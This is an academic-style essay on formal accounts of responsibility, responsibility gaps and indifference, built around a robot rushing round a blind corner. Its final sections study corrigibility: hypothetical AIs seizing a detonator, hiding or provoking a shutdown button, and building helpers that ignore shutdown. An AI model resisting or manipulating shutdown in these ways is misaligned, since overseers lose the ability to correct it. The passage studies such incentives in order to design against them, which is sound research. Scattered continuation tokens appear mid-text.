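The robot that rushes to save time and hits someone is only causally responsible. If it rushed in the hope of hitting someone, it is also motivationally responsible. Ramírez Abarca's later version requires knowledge as well as intention for motivational responsibility, so it would clear a robot that hoped to hit someone but didn't know it would. The earlier version is better here, since an attacker should not escape this responsibility just because it was unsure of success.

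In this logic, an intention is a set of situations that the agent considers possible before it acts, and the agent intends whatever is true in all of them. It therefore intends every side effect it considers inseparable from its aim. An agent who diverts the trolley to save the five intends the one man's death, because he dies in every situation in which the agent saves them. The bomber intends the passengers' deaths for the same reason. At the corner, a robot that wants to save time intends an injury only if it knows that someone is there. The operator I thus covers roughly what Ashton calls direct and oblique intent, but it can't be used to tell them apart.

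Ramírez Abarca and Broersen also rank blame by combining the modes with what the agent ought to have done. They treat an intentional but unknowing failure as less blameworthy than a knowing but unintentional one. US criminal law instead ranks purpose above knowledge, as Ashton explains. The legal order seems right for the robot that rushes in order to injure, since it is only unsure whether it will succeed.

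### What the agent should have known

An agent can have a low degree of blameworthiness only because its beliefs are wrong. If the robot put the risk at 0.001 instead of 0.1, its degree of blameworthiness would fall from 0.099 to 0.00099. As with the degree of blame, one can instead use the beliefs the agent should have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would do this for a driver who has had several beers, thinks an accident unlikely, and runs over a pedestrian.

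In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) use this idea to divide responsibility between an AI system and the people around it. In their main example, a model diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays and flags a case for a doctor if it is unsure. They call an error avoidable if the doctor working alone would not have made it, and inevitable otherwise. If the error was inevitable and the model had flagged the case, the doctor who decided is responsible. The model and the designers of the flagging mechanism share responsibility for every other error.

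They tested the scheme on a dataset of 5,863 images, with a weaker neural network as the model and a stronger one in place of the doctor. The model made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, which the stand-in doctor would have made too. It had flagged only 2 of the inevitable errors, so the scheme makes the model and its designers responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, including 83 of the inevitable ones.

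Qi and colleagues defend this result by saying that an AI system should always consider that asking a human might help. This is a sensible rule for designing such systems, but it makes the model responsible for outcomes that flagging would not have changed. It would be clearer to say that the model broke a rule in those 83 cases, and to hold it responsible for the error only in the 73 cases where the error was avoidable.

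Their overall figures for blameworthiness also depart from their own definition, which compares the probability of error with and without the AI system. For the X-rays, they use the drop in F1-score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.896 to 0.831. In a second example, GPT-4 replaces one of two human essay graders. The new grades have an agreement score of 0.478 with the original ones, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they give the degree of blameworthiness as 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. This measures how far the grades were from perfect agreement, without comparing them with the agreement human graders would have reached.

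For a robot at the corner, it helps to calculate the degree twice, once with the probability the robot assigned and once with the probability it should have assigned. If only the second result is high, the fault lies in how the robot formed its beliefs, and negligence becomes relevant.

### Agents without stated beliefs and aims

All these definitions assume that the agent has beliefs, and most assume that it has probabilities or utilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that agents do not "have" complete probability measures and utility functions. They add that people would disagree about which probabilities and utilities a reasonable person should have, and that maximizing expected utility may not be the right rule. Defining intention is especially difficult. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a standard textbook on multiagent systems calls the attempt "the road to hell". *The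 Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention for reinforcement-learning systems and language agents, but acknowledges that attributing intent to artificial agents is contentious.

The objection is less damaging to blameworthiness than it first appears, because the calculation needs only the probability of one outcome under each option and the difference in cost, not a complete description of what the agent believes and values. Rough estimates can also be enough. If the robot's estimate of the risk was between 0.05 and 0.2, its degree of blameworthiness was between 0.0495 and 0.198.

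The more serious difficulty is that different beliefs and aims can produce the same behavior. Suppose one robot puts the risk of injury at 0.1 and counts an injury as a loss of 5, while another puts the risk at 0.005 and counts an injury as a loss of 100. Rushing has an expected loss of 0.5 for both, less than the loss from looking, so both rush. Judged by their own beliefs, the first is blameworthy to degree 0.099 and the second to degree 0.005, approximately. A record of their behavior at this corner would not be enough to tell which robot was which.

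An experiment could tell the two robots apart. If an engineer takes both to a corner where each has reliable information that the risk is 0.1, the first will still rush, because its expected loss from rushing is 0.5, but the second will look, because its expected loss is now 10. A similar test works for intention. If a robot continues to rush at corners where rushing saves no time, saving time was not its only aim. Neither test requires finding a number inside the program, but the first test works only if the engineer can control what the robot believes, which may be much harder with a language model than with a delivery robot.

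## What it means not to be responsible

Investigators who conclude that a robot was not responsible for an injury may have very different facts in mind. Counterfactual responsibility makes these easy to list, because an agent is responsible only if every condition in the definition holds. The simplest version, in Naumov and Tao's *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018), requires only occurrence and ability, and other versions add knowledge and minimality. "Not responsible for φ" therefore means that at least one row of this table applies.

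| Why the group is not responsible | Example | Everyday excuse |
|---|---|---|
| φ did not occur | The robot rushes, but nobody is behind the corner | "No harm done" |
| It had no strategy that would have prevented φ | A truck cannot stop when the car in front brakes | "There was nothing I could do" |
| It had one but did not know which | Bob draws the wrong straw | "How was I to know?" |
| It knew, but so did a smaller group within it | Two of three factories poison a river that those two could have protected | "Leave the third one out of it" |

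The truck example comes from a true story in Jiang and Naumov (2025), *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. Naumov's uncle was driving his first car when he braked at a yellow light and a truck hit him from behind, breaking his neck, though he recovered. In their model, the truck driver can't prevent the collision and so is not responsible. The uncle is responsible because he could have prevented it by driving on. The straw example comes from *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob can't tell which is which. Officials in Northumberland, England, settled a tied council election by drawing straws in 2017.

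An agent is also not responsible if it has no strategy that it knows would prevent the outcome. Each of its plans could fail in some situation it cannot rule out, or against some behavior of the other agents, but one of those plans might still have worked. For example, a robot that doesn't brake because the floor may be oily is not responsible under this definition, but that doesn't mean there was nothing it could have done.

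A robot that rushes round a corner and happens to find it empty fails only one condition for responsibility, that the injury φ occurred. Because there was no injury, it has nothing to be excused for. Simply negating the definition of responsibility puts this robot in the same category as one that looked first, although only the robot that rushed took a risk.

### Three things that "not responsible" does not mean

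Not being responsible for an injury is different from being responsible for there being no injury. In stit logic, if φ means that someone is injured, the first is ¬[r dstit]φ and the second is [r dstit]¬φ. The first is true whenever the robot r does not see to an injury, but the second is true only if the robot sees to it that nobody is injured.

| | Sees to φ (someone is injured) | Sees to ¬φ (nobody is injured) |
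|---|---|---|
| Person there, robot rushes | Yes | No |
| Person there, robot looks | No | Yes |
| Nobody there, robot rushes | No | No |
| Nobody there, robot looks | No | No |

The lucky robot is responsible for neither φ nor ¬φ, so it can't take credit for nobody getting hurt. When nobody is there, the robot that looks gets no credit either, because nobody could have been hurt. But only the robot that looks knows its choice is safe.

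Omitting to do something is not a way of escaping responsibility either. Stit logic defines refraining from φ as seeing to it that one does not see to φ:

[a dstit]¬[a dstit]φ.

This formula is true exactly when the agent did not see to φ but could have. Replacing φ with ¬φ gives [a dstit]¬[a dstit]¬φ, which means that the agent refrains from preventing φ. Shi cites the result that, at a single moment of choice, an agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome exactly when the outcome occurs and the agent refrained from preventing it. The robot that rushes at someone refrains from preventing the injury, because it could have looked.

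*Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) defines omission in a form that a program can run. An agent omits an act if the conditions for the act hold, the agent does not perform it, and no higher-priority event preempts it. For instance, omitting to turn off a light causes it to stay on. Omissions can thus be causes in this model, whereas Karimian and colleagues never count doing nothing as an actual cause. Because each omission is tied to a particular act, a robot standing still omits many acts at once, most of them irrelevant.

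Finally, acting irresponsibly means falling short of a duty, so "irresponsible" is not the opposite of "responsible for φ". If a rule requires the robot to look, the lucky robot acted irresponsibly but is not responsible for any injury. A surgeon who carefully performs a dangerous operation may be responsible for the patient's death without having acted irresponsibly.

A rule may also apply to a combination of acts. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes two factories that each hold 10 kg of a pollutant, where 15 kg in the river is enough to kill the fish. Either factory may dump its pollutant, but not both. If both do, they have broken the rule and both are counterfactually responsible for the dead fish. But the rule doesn't determine which factory should have held back, so it can't be used to identify who acted irresponsibly.

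### Excuses, justifications and exemptions

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), J. L. Austin distinguishes two ways to defend oneself. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for an act but denies that it was wrong. Someone who offers an excuse admits that something bad happened but does not accept full responsibility, or any. P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) describes another kind of plea, such as that the person is only a small child. Philosophers now call this an exemption, because whoever makes it denies that the agent is a suitable candidate for blame at all.

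Of excuses, justifications and exemptions, only excuses correspond to a failure of the conditions about ability and knowledge. A robot that injures someone while rushing a defibrillator to a dying patient may have a justification, but it meets every condition and is counterfactually responsible for the injury. Exemptions apply earlier, when one decides what to include in the set of agents.

Fewer excuses count under the definition than people ordinarily accept. In a pair of cases from Austin, a man sets out to shoot his own donkey and kills his neighbor's. In the first case he mistakes the neighbor's donkey for his own, and in the second the animals move just as he fires. Austin says the man killed it by mistake in the first case and by accident in the second. But the man knew that not firing would keep both donkeys alive, so he is counterfactually responsible in both cases. To say he did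 it "by mistake" or "by accident" is to deny that he killed the neighbor's donkey knowingly or on purpose. Expressing that denial requires informational and motivational responsibility, which Ramírez Abarca distinguishes from the causal kind. Austin also observes that few excuses remove blame completely, whereas each of the four conditions either holds or fails.

A stone that rolls downhill into someone is not responsible, because it never had a choice. Berreby and colleagues similarly remark that an omission requires an act to omit. A guard who sleeps through a burglary did have a strategy to prevent it, because the alarm button was within reach, but did not know that there was a burglar to stop.

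That excuse may fail, because the definition considers every point on the way to the outcome. If the guard could have stayed awake, and knew that this would be enough to stop a burglar, the guard is responsible. If somebody drugged the guard's coffee, the excuse holds. A model that started a minute earlier might also remove the truck driver's excuse by including the option of keeping a greater distance, but no earlier start would give the stone a choice.

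A strategy can include a nap and still be one the guard knows will work. Suppose the guard knows that an alarm clock will ring before any burglar can reach the safe. Then the plan "sleep, wake up, then keep watch" works, although the guard knows nothing while asleep. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* uses a similar but abstract example to show that requiring an agent to know what to do at every step is too strict.

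### When every agent has an excuse

People use "responsibility gap" in more than one sense. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) traces the term to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that nobody can be responsible for what a learning machine does if its behavior is unpredictable in principle. Other writers use it for harm by an agent that is exempt because it lacks moral agency, when nobody else is responsible in its place. In the formal literature on group decisions, a gap is an outcome for which no single agent is responsible because each has an excuse, even though all of them are proper agents.

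*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* illustrates this with the rule for launching American Minuteman II missiles. The President must order the launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three people are counterfactually responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. If the country is attacked and the President gives no order, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the failure to strike back. The President could not have guaranteed a launch, since either officer might have refused.

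The paper proves that, when everyone knows all earlier moves, a yes-or-no decision procedure has no gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a procedure, every path reaches a point where one agent can settle the matter either way, whatever the others do. One example is a dean who may decide alone or hand the question to a committee. However the committee votes, the dean is responsible for the result and no individual member is.

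The opposite problem is diffusion, in which several agents are responsible for the same outcome and each can blame the others. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) gives the example of a bill that the US Congress passes and the President vetoes. If Congress then fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, since the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. Naumov and Tao prove that when agents move one at a time, only elected dictatorships can avoid diffusion. With two agents, diffusion is avoidable only if one of them can impose either result from the start. This condition is not sufficient, because Congress, treated as one agent, can always get its way and the procedure still allows diffusion.

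These theorems are less bleak than they sound, because they require the right number of responsible agents for both good and bad outcomes. Jiang and Naumov consider only violations of a rule, and find procedures other than dictatorships that have neither gaps nor diffusion. In one of their examples, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires a woman and a man in costumes of the same color. Without consulting each other, Ann picks red, Bob white and Charles blue. The team is disqualified, and there is a responsibility gap because none of them could have guaranteed a match.

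The team can close the responsibility gap by choosing in turn. If Ann goes first, then Bob, then Charles, both men can match her, so both are responsible if neither does. If Bob and Charles go before Ann, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible for a mismatch. Taking turns does not always help, though. In the clemency case, release requires the agreement of both the Board and the Governor, and if whichever decides first refuses, nobody is counterfactually responsible.

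### Responsibility for a gap

Somebody may be responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for φ. *Higher-Order Responsibility* develops this idea with the two factories, each now holding 20 kg of pollutant, enough for either to kill the fish alone. The table covers the three ways the fish die. When A goes first, B sees A's choice before making its own.

| A dumps | B dumps | Responsible, if they choose at once | Responsible, if A goes first | Second-order responsible, if A goes first |
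|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Nobody | B | Nobody |
| Yes | No | Nobody | Nobody | A |
| Yes | Yes | Nobody | Nobody | A |

If A dumps, A is not counterfactually responsible, because holding back would not have guaranteed that the fish survived. But it would have guaranteed that there was no gap, since B would then have been responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A second-order responsible, meaning counterfactually responsible for the gap.

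C_a φ means that a is counterfactually responsible for φ. The gap is the statement φ ∧ ¬C_A φ ∧ ¬C_B φ, and A is second-order responsible if A is counterfactually responsible for that whole statement. One can define A's responsibility for B's not being responsible in the same way, as C_A(φ ∧ ¬C_B φ). The φ inside the brackets is essential because B also counts as not responsible if the fish live. A cannot rule that out, so C_A(¬C_B φ) would be false whatever A did.

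The definition extends to higher orders. A reviewer who fails to review a conference paper is responsible for the missing review. If the chair never assigned a reviewer, the chair is second-order responsible for it. If the chair was ill and nobody appointed a replacement, there is a second-order gap, and someone may be third-order responsible for that gap.

Jiang and Naumov prove that this regress ends. If n agents each act once, in a fixed order and knowing all earlier choices, then any avoidable violation leaves someone responsible at order n or below. They work backward from the last agent, using a set of choices, one per agent, that would have avoided the violation. If everyone but the last agent followed these choices, the last agent could have prevented the violation and is responsible. If everyone but the last two did, the second-to-last agent could have followed them too, which would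 have left the last agent responsible for any violation. So either someone is already responsible, or the second-to-last agent is second-order responsible. Repeating this reasoning back to the first agent takes at most n steps.

Shi had proved a similar result for games in which an agent may act several times, but in those games the regress may need up to one order fewer than the number of end points. A game in which three factories each make one yes-or-no choice has eight end points, so Shi's bound is seven orders and Jiang and Naumov's is three.

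To show that a procedure has no gaps, one has to verify that for all choices that break the rule, there is an agent with an alternative that makes the rule hold for all choices the later agents might make. This pattern of "for all", "there is", "for all" puts the problem in the class Π₃, and Jiang and Naumov prove that it is Π₃-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in that class. Checking for diffusion is complete for the easier class Π₂. Surprisingly, checking that a procedure has neither gaps nor diffusion is also only Π₂-complete, even though it includes the harder question of whether there are gaps. Each further order of responsibility adds two alternations, so checking whether responsibility up to order d closes every gap is Π₂d₊₁-complete.

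No method can solve all such problems in polynomial time unless P = NP. These results assume that a short formula describes the rule. Shi's faster method works on the fully written-out tree, which quickly becomes too large as the number of agents grows.

### The price of closing every gap

A stricter definition of responsibility might remove gaps, but agents might then be unable to avoid responsibility. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (Hiller and Heitzig, 2021) illustrates this with an example called "cooling vs. heating". Humanity does not know whether an ice age is coming. Emitting greenhouse gases would avert an ice age, but would cause catastrophic heating if none was coming. Either choice may therefore lead to disaster, and either may be the only way to avoid it. Hiller and Heitzig conclude that one should assign responsibility in all the cases or in none, depending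 on whether one would rather prevent gaps or ensure that agents can always avoid responsibility.

Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, turn this into a theorem. They consider three requirements for a measure of responsibility:

- **Equal treatment:** The same act counts equally in situations that the agent cannot tell apart.
- **No gaps:** If a bad outcome was not inevitable and did not depend on chance or nature, some agent or group has at least some responsibility for it.
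- **No unavoidable responsibility:** Every agent and group has a strategy at the start that guarantees it will not be responsible.

They prove that no measure can satisfy all three. In their example, two autonomous vehicles approach each other on a two-lane street. They pass safely if both move to their own left or both to their own right, and otherwise crash. The second vehicle does not know which way the first has gone. To avoid a gap after a crash, some move must count against somebody. But nothing in the example distinguishes left from right, so if moving right counts against a vehicle, moving left does too, and the vehicle is responsible whatever it does.

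Hiller and colleagues offer two measures of responsibility. The first sets a vehicle's responsibility equal to the risk it took in the worst case, which is 1 in either lane. This leaves no responsibility gap, but neither vehicle can avoid responsibility. The second subtracts the smallest risk the vehicle could have taken, which is also 1, so its responsibility is 0 in either lane. A crash then leaves a gap because neither vehicle is individually responsible.

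Counterfactual responsibility with the knowledge condition satisfies the second measure. An agent can always avoid it, because if the agent knows a strategy that prevents φ, it can follow that strategy and φ will not occur. Gaps arise because the definition accepts ignorance and inability as excuses. They are avoidable at the blind corner, since looking is safe whether or not a person is there. The two measures conflict only when no available act is safe in every situation the agent must consider.

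Hiller and colleagues deliberately leave duties out of their measure, and a duty could resolve the conflict between the vehicles. If a traffic rule required both to keep left, one could assign responsibility for a crash to any vehicle that moved right. Every crash would then have at least one responsible vehicle, and each vehicle could avoid responsibility by keeping left.

### Defects of the definition and facts about groups

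Some responsibility gaps exist only because a definition is too narrow. When factory A pours 20 kg of pollutant into the river, it kills the fish, whatever B does. It is strange to say only that A is responsible for nobody being accountable. Under active responsibility, A saw to the death of the fish, which is the natural verdict. If both active and counterfactual responsibility count, Shi's result rules out such gaps whenever two agents take turns and know each other's earlier moves.

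The gap between the two vehicles is different because neither vehicle guaranteed the crash or could have guaranteed a safe passage alone. Together they could have guaranteed one, so they are responsible as a group but not individually. Each vehicle is passively responsible, since changing lanes would have avoided the crash, but in that sense the robot that guesses the wrong code for a safe is responsible too. It is more accurate to accept the gap as a fact about what the two vehicles were able to do, and someone could change that. Jiang and Naumov point out that yield signs and the rule of priority to the right change it by settling who must decide after whom.

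*The Accountability Horizon* contrasts "fatalists" such as Matthias, who think the responsibility gap created by learning machines cannot be closed, with "deflationists", who think existing institutions can deal with it. Counterfactual responsibility gives the fatalists little support. A company that cannot predict what its robot will do can still leave the robot in the depot, and knows that this would prevent any injury. Unpredictability creates a gap only under a stricter definition, such as one that requires the company to have foreseen the particular kind of harm. The deflationists are right that an insurer can compensate the victim of a crash without finding anyone responsible, but the makers of the vehicles do not learn from this what to change.

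Some responsibility gaps are also not worth closing. By the theorem about elected dictatorships, a launch procedure without gaps would have to give some person, at some point, the power to launch the missiles alone. The two-key rule exists to prevent this, and preventing it matters more than having someone to hold responsible when a launch does not happen.

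## Four formal meanings of indifference

A robot that hits someone while rushing to save time did not intend the injury, but people may still object that it was indifferent to the injury. Indifference has at least four formal meanings, and an agent can be indifferent to an outcome φ in one sense but not in the others.

- Neutral agency: the agent sees to neither φ nor ¬φ.
- Equal preference: the agent ranks φ and ¬φ equally, other things equal.
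- Insensitivity: the agent would make the same choice however likely φ was.
- No incentive: the agent gains nothing by influencing φ.

### The weight on an injury

In the corner case, an injury counts as a loss of 100. Multiplying this loss by a weight w below 1 represents a robot that cares less about injury. Its total loss is 100wI + T, where I is 1 if someone is injured and 0 otherwise, and T is the time lost. If the probability that a person is there is p, rushing has an expected loss of 100wp and looking has a loss of 1. The robot therefore rushes when 100wp is less than 1, which for p = 0.1 means when w is less than 0.1.

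| Weight w | Choice when the risk is 0.1 | Risk above which it looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | Rushes | 0.2 |
| 0.005 | Rushes | None |
| 0 | Rushes | None |

At a risk of 0.1, the robot with w = 0.05 behaves like the one with w = 0. But it does look when the risk exceeds 0.2, so it is not indifferent to injuries, though it gives them far too little weight. The robot with w = 0.005 counts an injury as a loss of 0.5, so it would injure someone for certain rather than lose 1 unit of time.

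### Neutral agency

Stig Kanger, Lars Lindahl and Ingmar Pörn used logics of agency to analyze rights, duties and influence. These logics have an operator E_a φ, "a brings it about that φ", and the deliberative stit is one version of it. As Sergot explains in *Normative Positions*, an agent can take three positions toward an outcome. It can bring about φ, bring about ¬φ, or do neither. Lindahl's name for doing neither is passivity:

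Pass_a φ = ¬E_a φ ∧ ¬E_a ¬φ.

Sergot further divides passivity by whether φ is true. Suppose a robot is charging in the depot. It is passive toward an injury that happened if another robot injures someone, and toward an injury that did not happen if nobody is hurt.

An agent can act and still be passive toward an outcome. A robot that rushes round an empty corner is passive toward the injury, because it sees to neither φ nor ¬φ. Passivity concerns what an agent brings about, not its attitude. In *The logic of unwitting collective agency* (Sergot, 2008), "brings it about" covers unintended and even accidental consequences, and the agents may be simple computational devices.

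One of Sergot's examples shows how much passivity differs from impartiality. A judge may see to it that a prisoner goes to prison or see to it that the prisoner does not, but must do one or the other. The law thus forbids the judge to be passive, though it expects the judge to have no personal stake in the result.

### Equal preference

If two outcomes take the same time but someone is injured in only one of them, their values differ by 100w, so the robot ranks them equally only if w = 0. This conclusion depends on the condition "other things equal".

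*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) calls an agent indifferent between two sets of possible worlds if its expected utility is the same given either one. Suppose a robot with w = 0 tosses a fair coin to decide whether to rush. An injury then has probability 0.05 and occurs only if the robot rushed, so the expected utility given an injury is 0. Given no injury, the probability that the robot looked is 0.5/0.95, so the expected utility is about −0.53. By this comparison the robot prefers an injury, but only because an injury is evidence that it saved time.

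Armstrong avoids this problem by comparing only worlds with the same history up to the event in question. Once the robot has decided to rush, its utility is 0 whether or not anyone is hurt.

Holding other things equal also assumes that the ranking stays the same whatever those other things are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states this as a formal condition, mutual preferential independence, for an agent's preferences about its tasks and about being shut down. The corner robot's preferences meet the same condition because its losses add up. If a robot minded injuries only when it was ahead of schedule, whether it was indifferent to them would depend on its progress.

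### Insensitivity

At the corner, a robot is insensitive if it makes the same choice whatever the probability that a person is there. The robots with w = 0 and w = 0.005 are both insensitive because they always rush. A robot that follows an absolute rule to look at every corner is also insensitive, though nobody would call it indifferent to injuries in the ordinary sense.

An agent's sensitivity to a variable is equally poor evidence that it cares about that variable. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the related notion of a response incentive. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable's value would sometimes change the decision. In the paper's example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The example assumes that race affects which high school an applicant attended, that the school affects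 the grade, and that gender affects neither. The model receives the school and the gender but not the race. If it predicts as accurately as it can, it responds to race through the school, but it has no incentive to respond to gender. Its predictions depend on race even though its objective contains only accuracy and so gives it no preference about anyone's race.

### No incentive

A causal influence diagram is a causal model in which some nodes represent the agent's decisions and others its utility. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its utility would change if its decision could influence X separately from everything else. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility.

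At the corner, arrows lead from the robot's act to the injury and from the injury to the robot's utility. If w = 0, the second arrow disappears, and the robot has no incentive to prevent injuries. If w = 0.05 and the risk is 0.1, the robot's best choice is to rush, with an expected loss of 0.5. If it could keep the time saved by rushing, but with the injury set to what it would have been had the robot looked, the loss would be 0. The robot therefore has an incentive to prevent injuries, but the incentive is too weak to make it look. The diagram alone cannot show that weakness, because it does not represent the strength of incentives.

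A variable can matter to an agent without giving it a control incentive. A robot with w = 1 would be better off if it could make sure nobody was behind the corner. Everitt and colleagues call this positive value of control. But the robot's choice has no effect on whether anyone is there, so it has no control incentive on the person's presence.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that an agent can intend to cause an outcome only if the same chain of arrows is present. Foreseen side effects, such as the passengers' deaths in the insurance bombing, are not on such a chain if they don't affect the agent's utility.

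Side effects can even be systematic. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) discusses an algorithm that chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game. Matching a player against someone with a flashy, expensive sword can persuade the player to buy one. A designer could remove the incentive to persuade by rewarding the algorithm for the purchases the player would make with their original opinion of the swords, everything else being equal. This works if the match affects the player's opinion and their knowledge of the game independently. If the two are correlated, the algorithm can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the opinion. Everitt and Carey's group accepted that an agent can influence a variable without having an incentive to, and added "instrumental" to the name of the concept to separate incentives from side effects.

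### Cases that separate the four

The table compares six cases. The delayed robot has w = 0, but a collision delays it by 20 units of time. Rushing at a risk of 0.1 has an expected loss of 2 units, so the robot looks. It would rush only if the risk were below 0.05.

| Agent and outcome | Neutral agency | Equal preference | Insensitivity | No incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with w = 0 rushes into someone | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
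| Robot with w = 1 looks, and nobody is there | Yes | No | No | No |
| Robot with w = 0.005 rushes into someone | No | No | Yes | No |
| Delayed robot looks, and someone is there | No | Yes | No | No |
| Grade predictor, and an applicant's race | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robot with w = 1, and an injury in another city | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Each of the four meanings therefore holds in some case where another fails. In the last row, the robot would prefer that the distant injury not happen, but it can do nothing about it.

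### What "does not want" can mean

A manufacturer might say that its robot does not want to hurt anyone. Most listeners would take this to mean that the robot wants nobody to get hurt. Taken literally, though, the statement is also true of a robot with w = 0. If W_r φ means that the robot r wants φ, there are three different claims:

- r does not want φ: ¬W_r φ
- r wants φ not to happen: W_r ¬φ
- r has no attitude either way: ¬W_r φ ∧ ¬W_r ¬φ

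The robot with w = 1 satisfies the first two formulas, and the robot with w = 0 satisfies the first and the last. A robot with a negative weight gains from injuries and satisfies none of them.

The formula for having no attitude has the same structure as Lindahl's passivity, but an agent can want both φ and ¬φ, whereas nobody can bring about both, since both would then have to be true. For example, a driver who hopes that a meeting will go ahead and also hopes for a free afternoon is torn, and therefore not indifferent.

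An agent with no attitude toward φ may rank φ and ¬φ equally, or it may not rank them at all. Adding a coin to one option can reveal the difference, because an agent that ranks the two equally will then choose that option, while an agent with no ranking may still choose either. A robot whose model has no variable for injuries is a further case, because it has nothing to rank. It behaves at the corner like a robot with w = 0, but to repair it, an engineer would have to add the missing variable before giving it a weight.

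### Indifference as a lack of concern

People who complain of indifference usually mean a moral fault. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson argues that resentment and gratitude respond to the good will, ill will or indifference toward us that other people's actions express. If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much by accident as out of contempt, but I will resent it only if it showed contempt for me.

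Nomy Arpaly develops a similar view in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). She holds that people deserve blame for wrong actions that express ill will or too little good will. She judges people by the concern that actually moves them, which may differ from what they believe about themselves. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong, and Arpaly thinks he deserves praise because he is responding to Jim as a fellow human being. In later work with Timothy Schroeder, she treats good will as an intrinsic desire for what is right or good, and moral indifference as the lack of it.

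Equal preference comes closest to moral indifference, because it depends on whether the outcome matters to the agent apart from its further effects. The delayed robot is careful only because collisions waste time. Neither insensitivity nor the lack of an incentive detects this indifference. Neutral agency is even further from moral indifference, because it depends on what the agent brings about and not on why.

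Even so, equal preference is neither necessary nor sufficient for the moral fault. It is unnecessary because concern comes in degrees. If the robot with w = 0.05 hits someone, it is not indifferent in any of the four senses, but it treats an injury as only a twentieth as bad as it is. A person who weighed injuries that way while driving would show far too little concern for others. Equal preference is insufficient because many things do not call for concern. A robot can be indifferent to the color of the parcels it carries without fault, and a judge should be indifferent to which party wins. Moral indifference is therefore better defined as giving an outcome less weight than it deserves, with w = 0 as the extreme case.

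A single act rarely reveals how much weight a robot gives to injuries, because a robot that gives them too little weight and one that underestimates the risk may both rush. R. A. Duff's practical indifference, which matters for recklessness, is a lack of concern shown in the action itself. It is also unclear whether a number in a robot's program can amount to concern at all, but the weight at least describes the pattern of choices that a lack of concern would produce.

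### Indifference by design

Engineers may sometimes want to build indifference into an AI system. Armstrong imagines a system with explosives attached and a person ready to set them off if it turns against people. An AI with a stake in its own survival would have a reason to seize the detonator first. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no such reason, because taking the detonator would only complicate its plans.

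*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies the same idea with a shutdown button. Its goal is an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. Suppose a robot expects to gain 10 from its deliveries if nobody presses the button, and the probability of a press is 0.5. For 1 unit of effort, it can either hide the button, which lowers the probability to 0.1, or provoke people into pressing it, which raises it to 0.9. The table gives the robot's expected utility.

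| Payment for being shut down | Leave the button alone | Hide it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 18 |
| Whatever it would have gained by continuing | 10 | 9 | 9 |

If the payment is too low, the robot hides the button, and if it is too high, the robot provokes a press. A fixed payment of 10 would also work, but only until the robot's prospects changed. After winning a lottery, for example, it would again have a reason to avoid shutdown. Soares and colleagues therefore recalculate the payment for each act a. If U_N is the utility for normal operation and U_S the utility for shutdown, a shutdown brings U_S plus the correction

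f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

They prove that the agent will then not accept any loss, however small, to change the probability of a press. It still responds to the button, because f does not depend on what the agent does after the press.

The same proof implies that the agent will not give up any utility to keep the button working, because indifference removes its reason to protect an outcome as well as its reason to cause it. Suppose the robot can save 0.01 units of effort by building a helper that ignores the button, and that this lowers U_S by a million. The correction adds the million back, so the robot builds the disobedient helper, expecting a utility of 10.01 rather than the 10 it would get with an obedient one.

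Small incentives can also decide what an indifferent robot does. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version in which the robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the button is slightly less convenient, but would avoid the button if that were slightly more convenient.

The correction can give the agent a new reason to press the button. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected utility given no press is then 10, and the correction sets the expected utility given a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". Armstrong had recommended using an event like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed, but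 a button is useful only if people press it in response to what they see.

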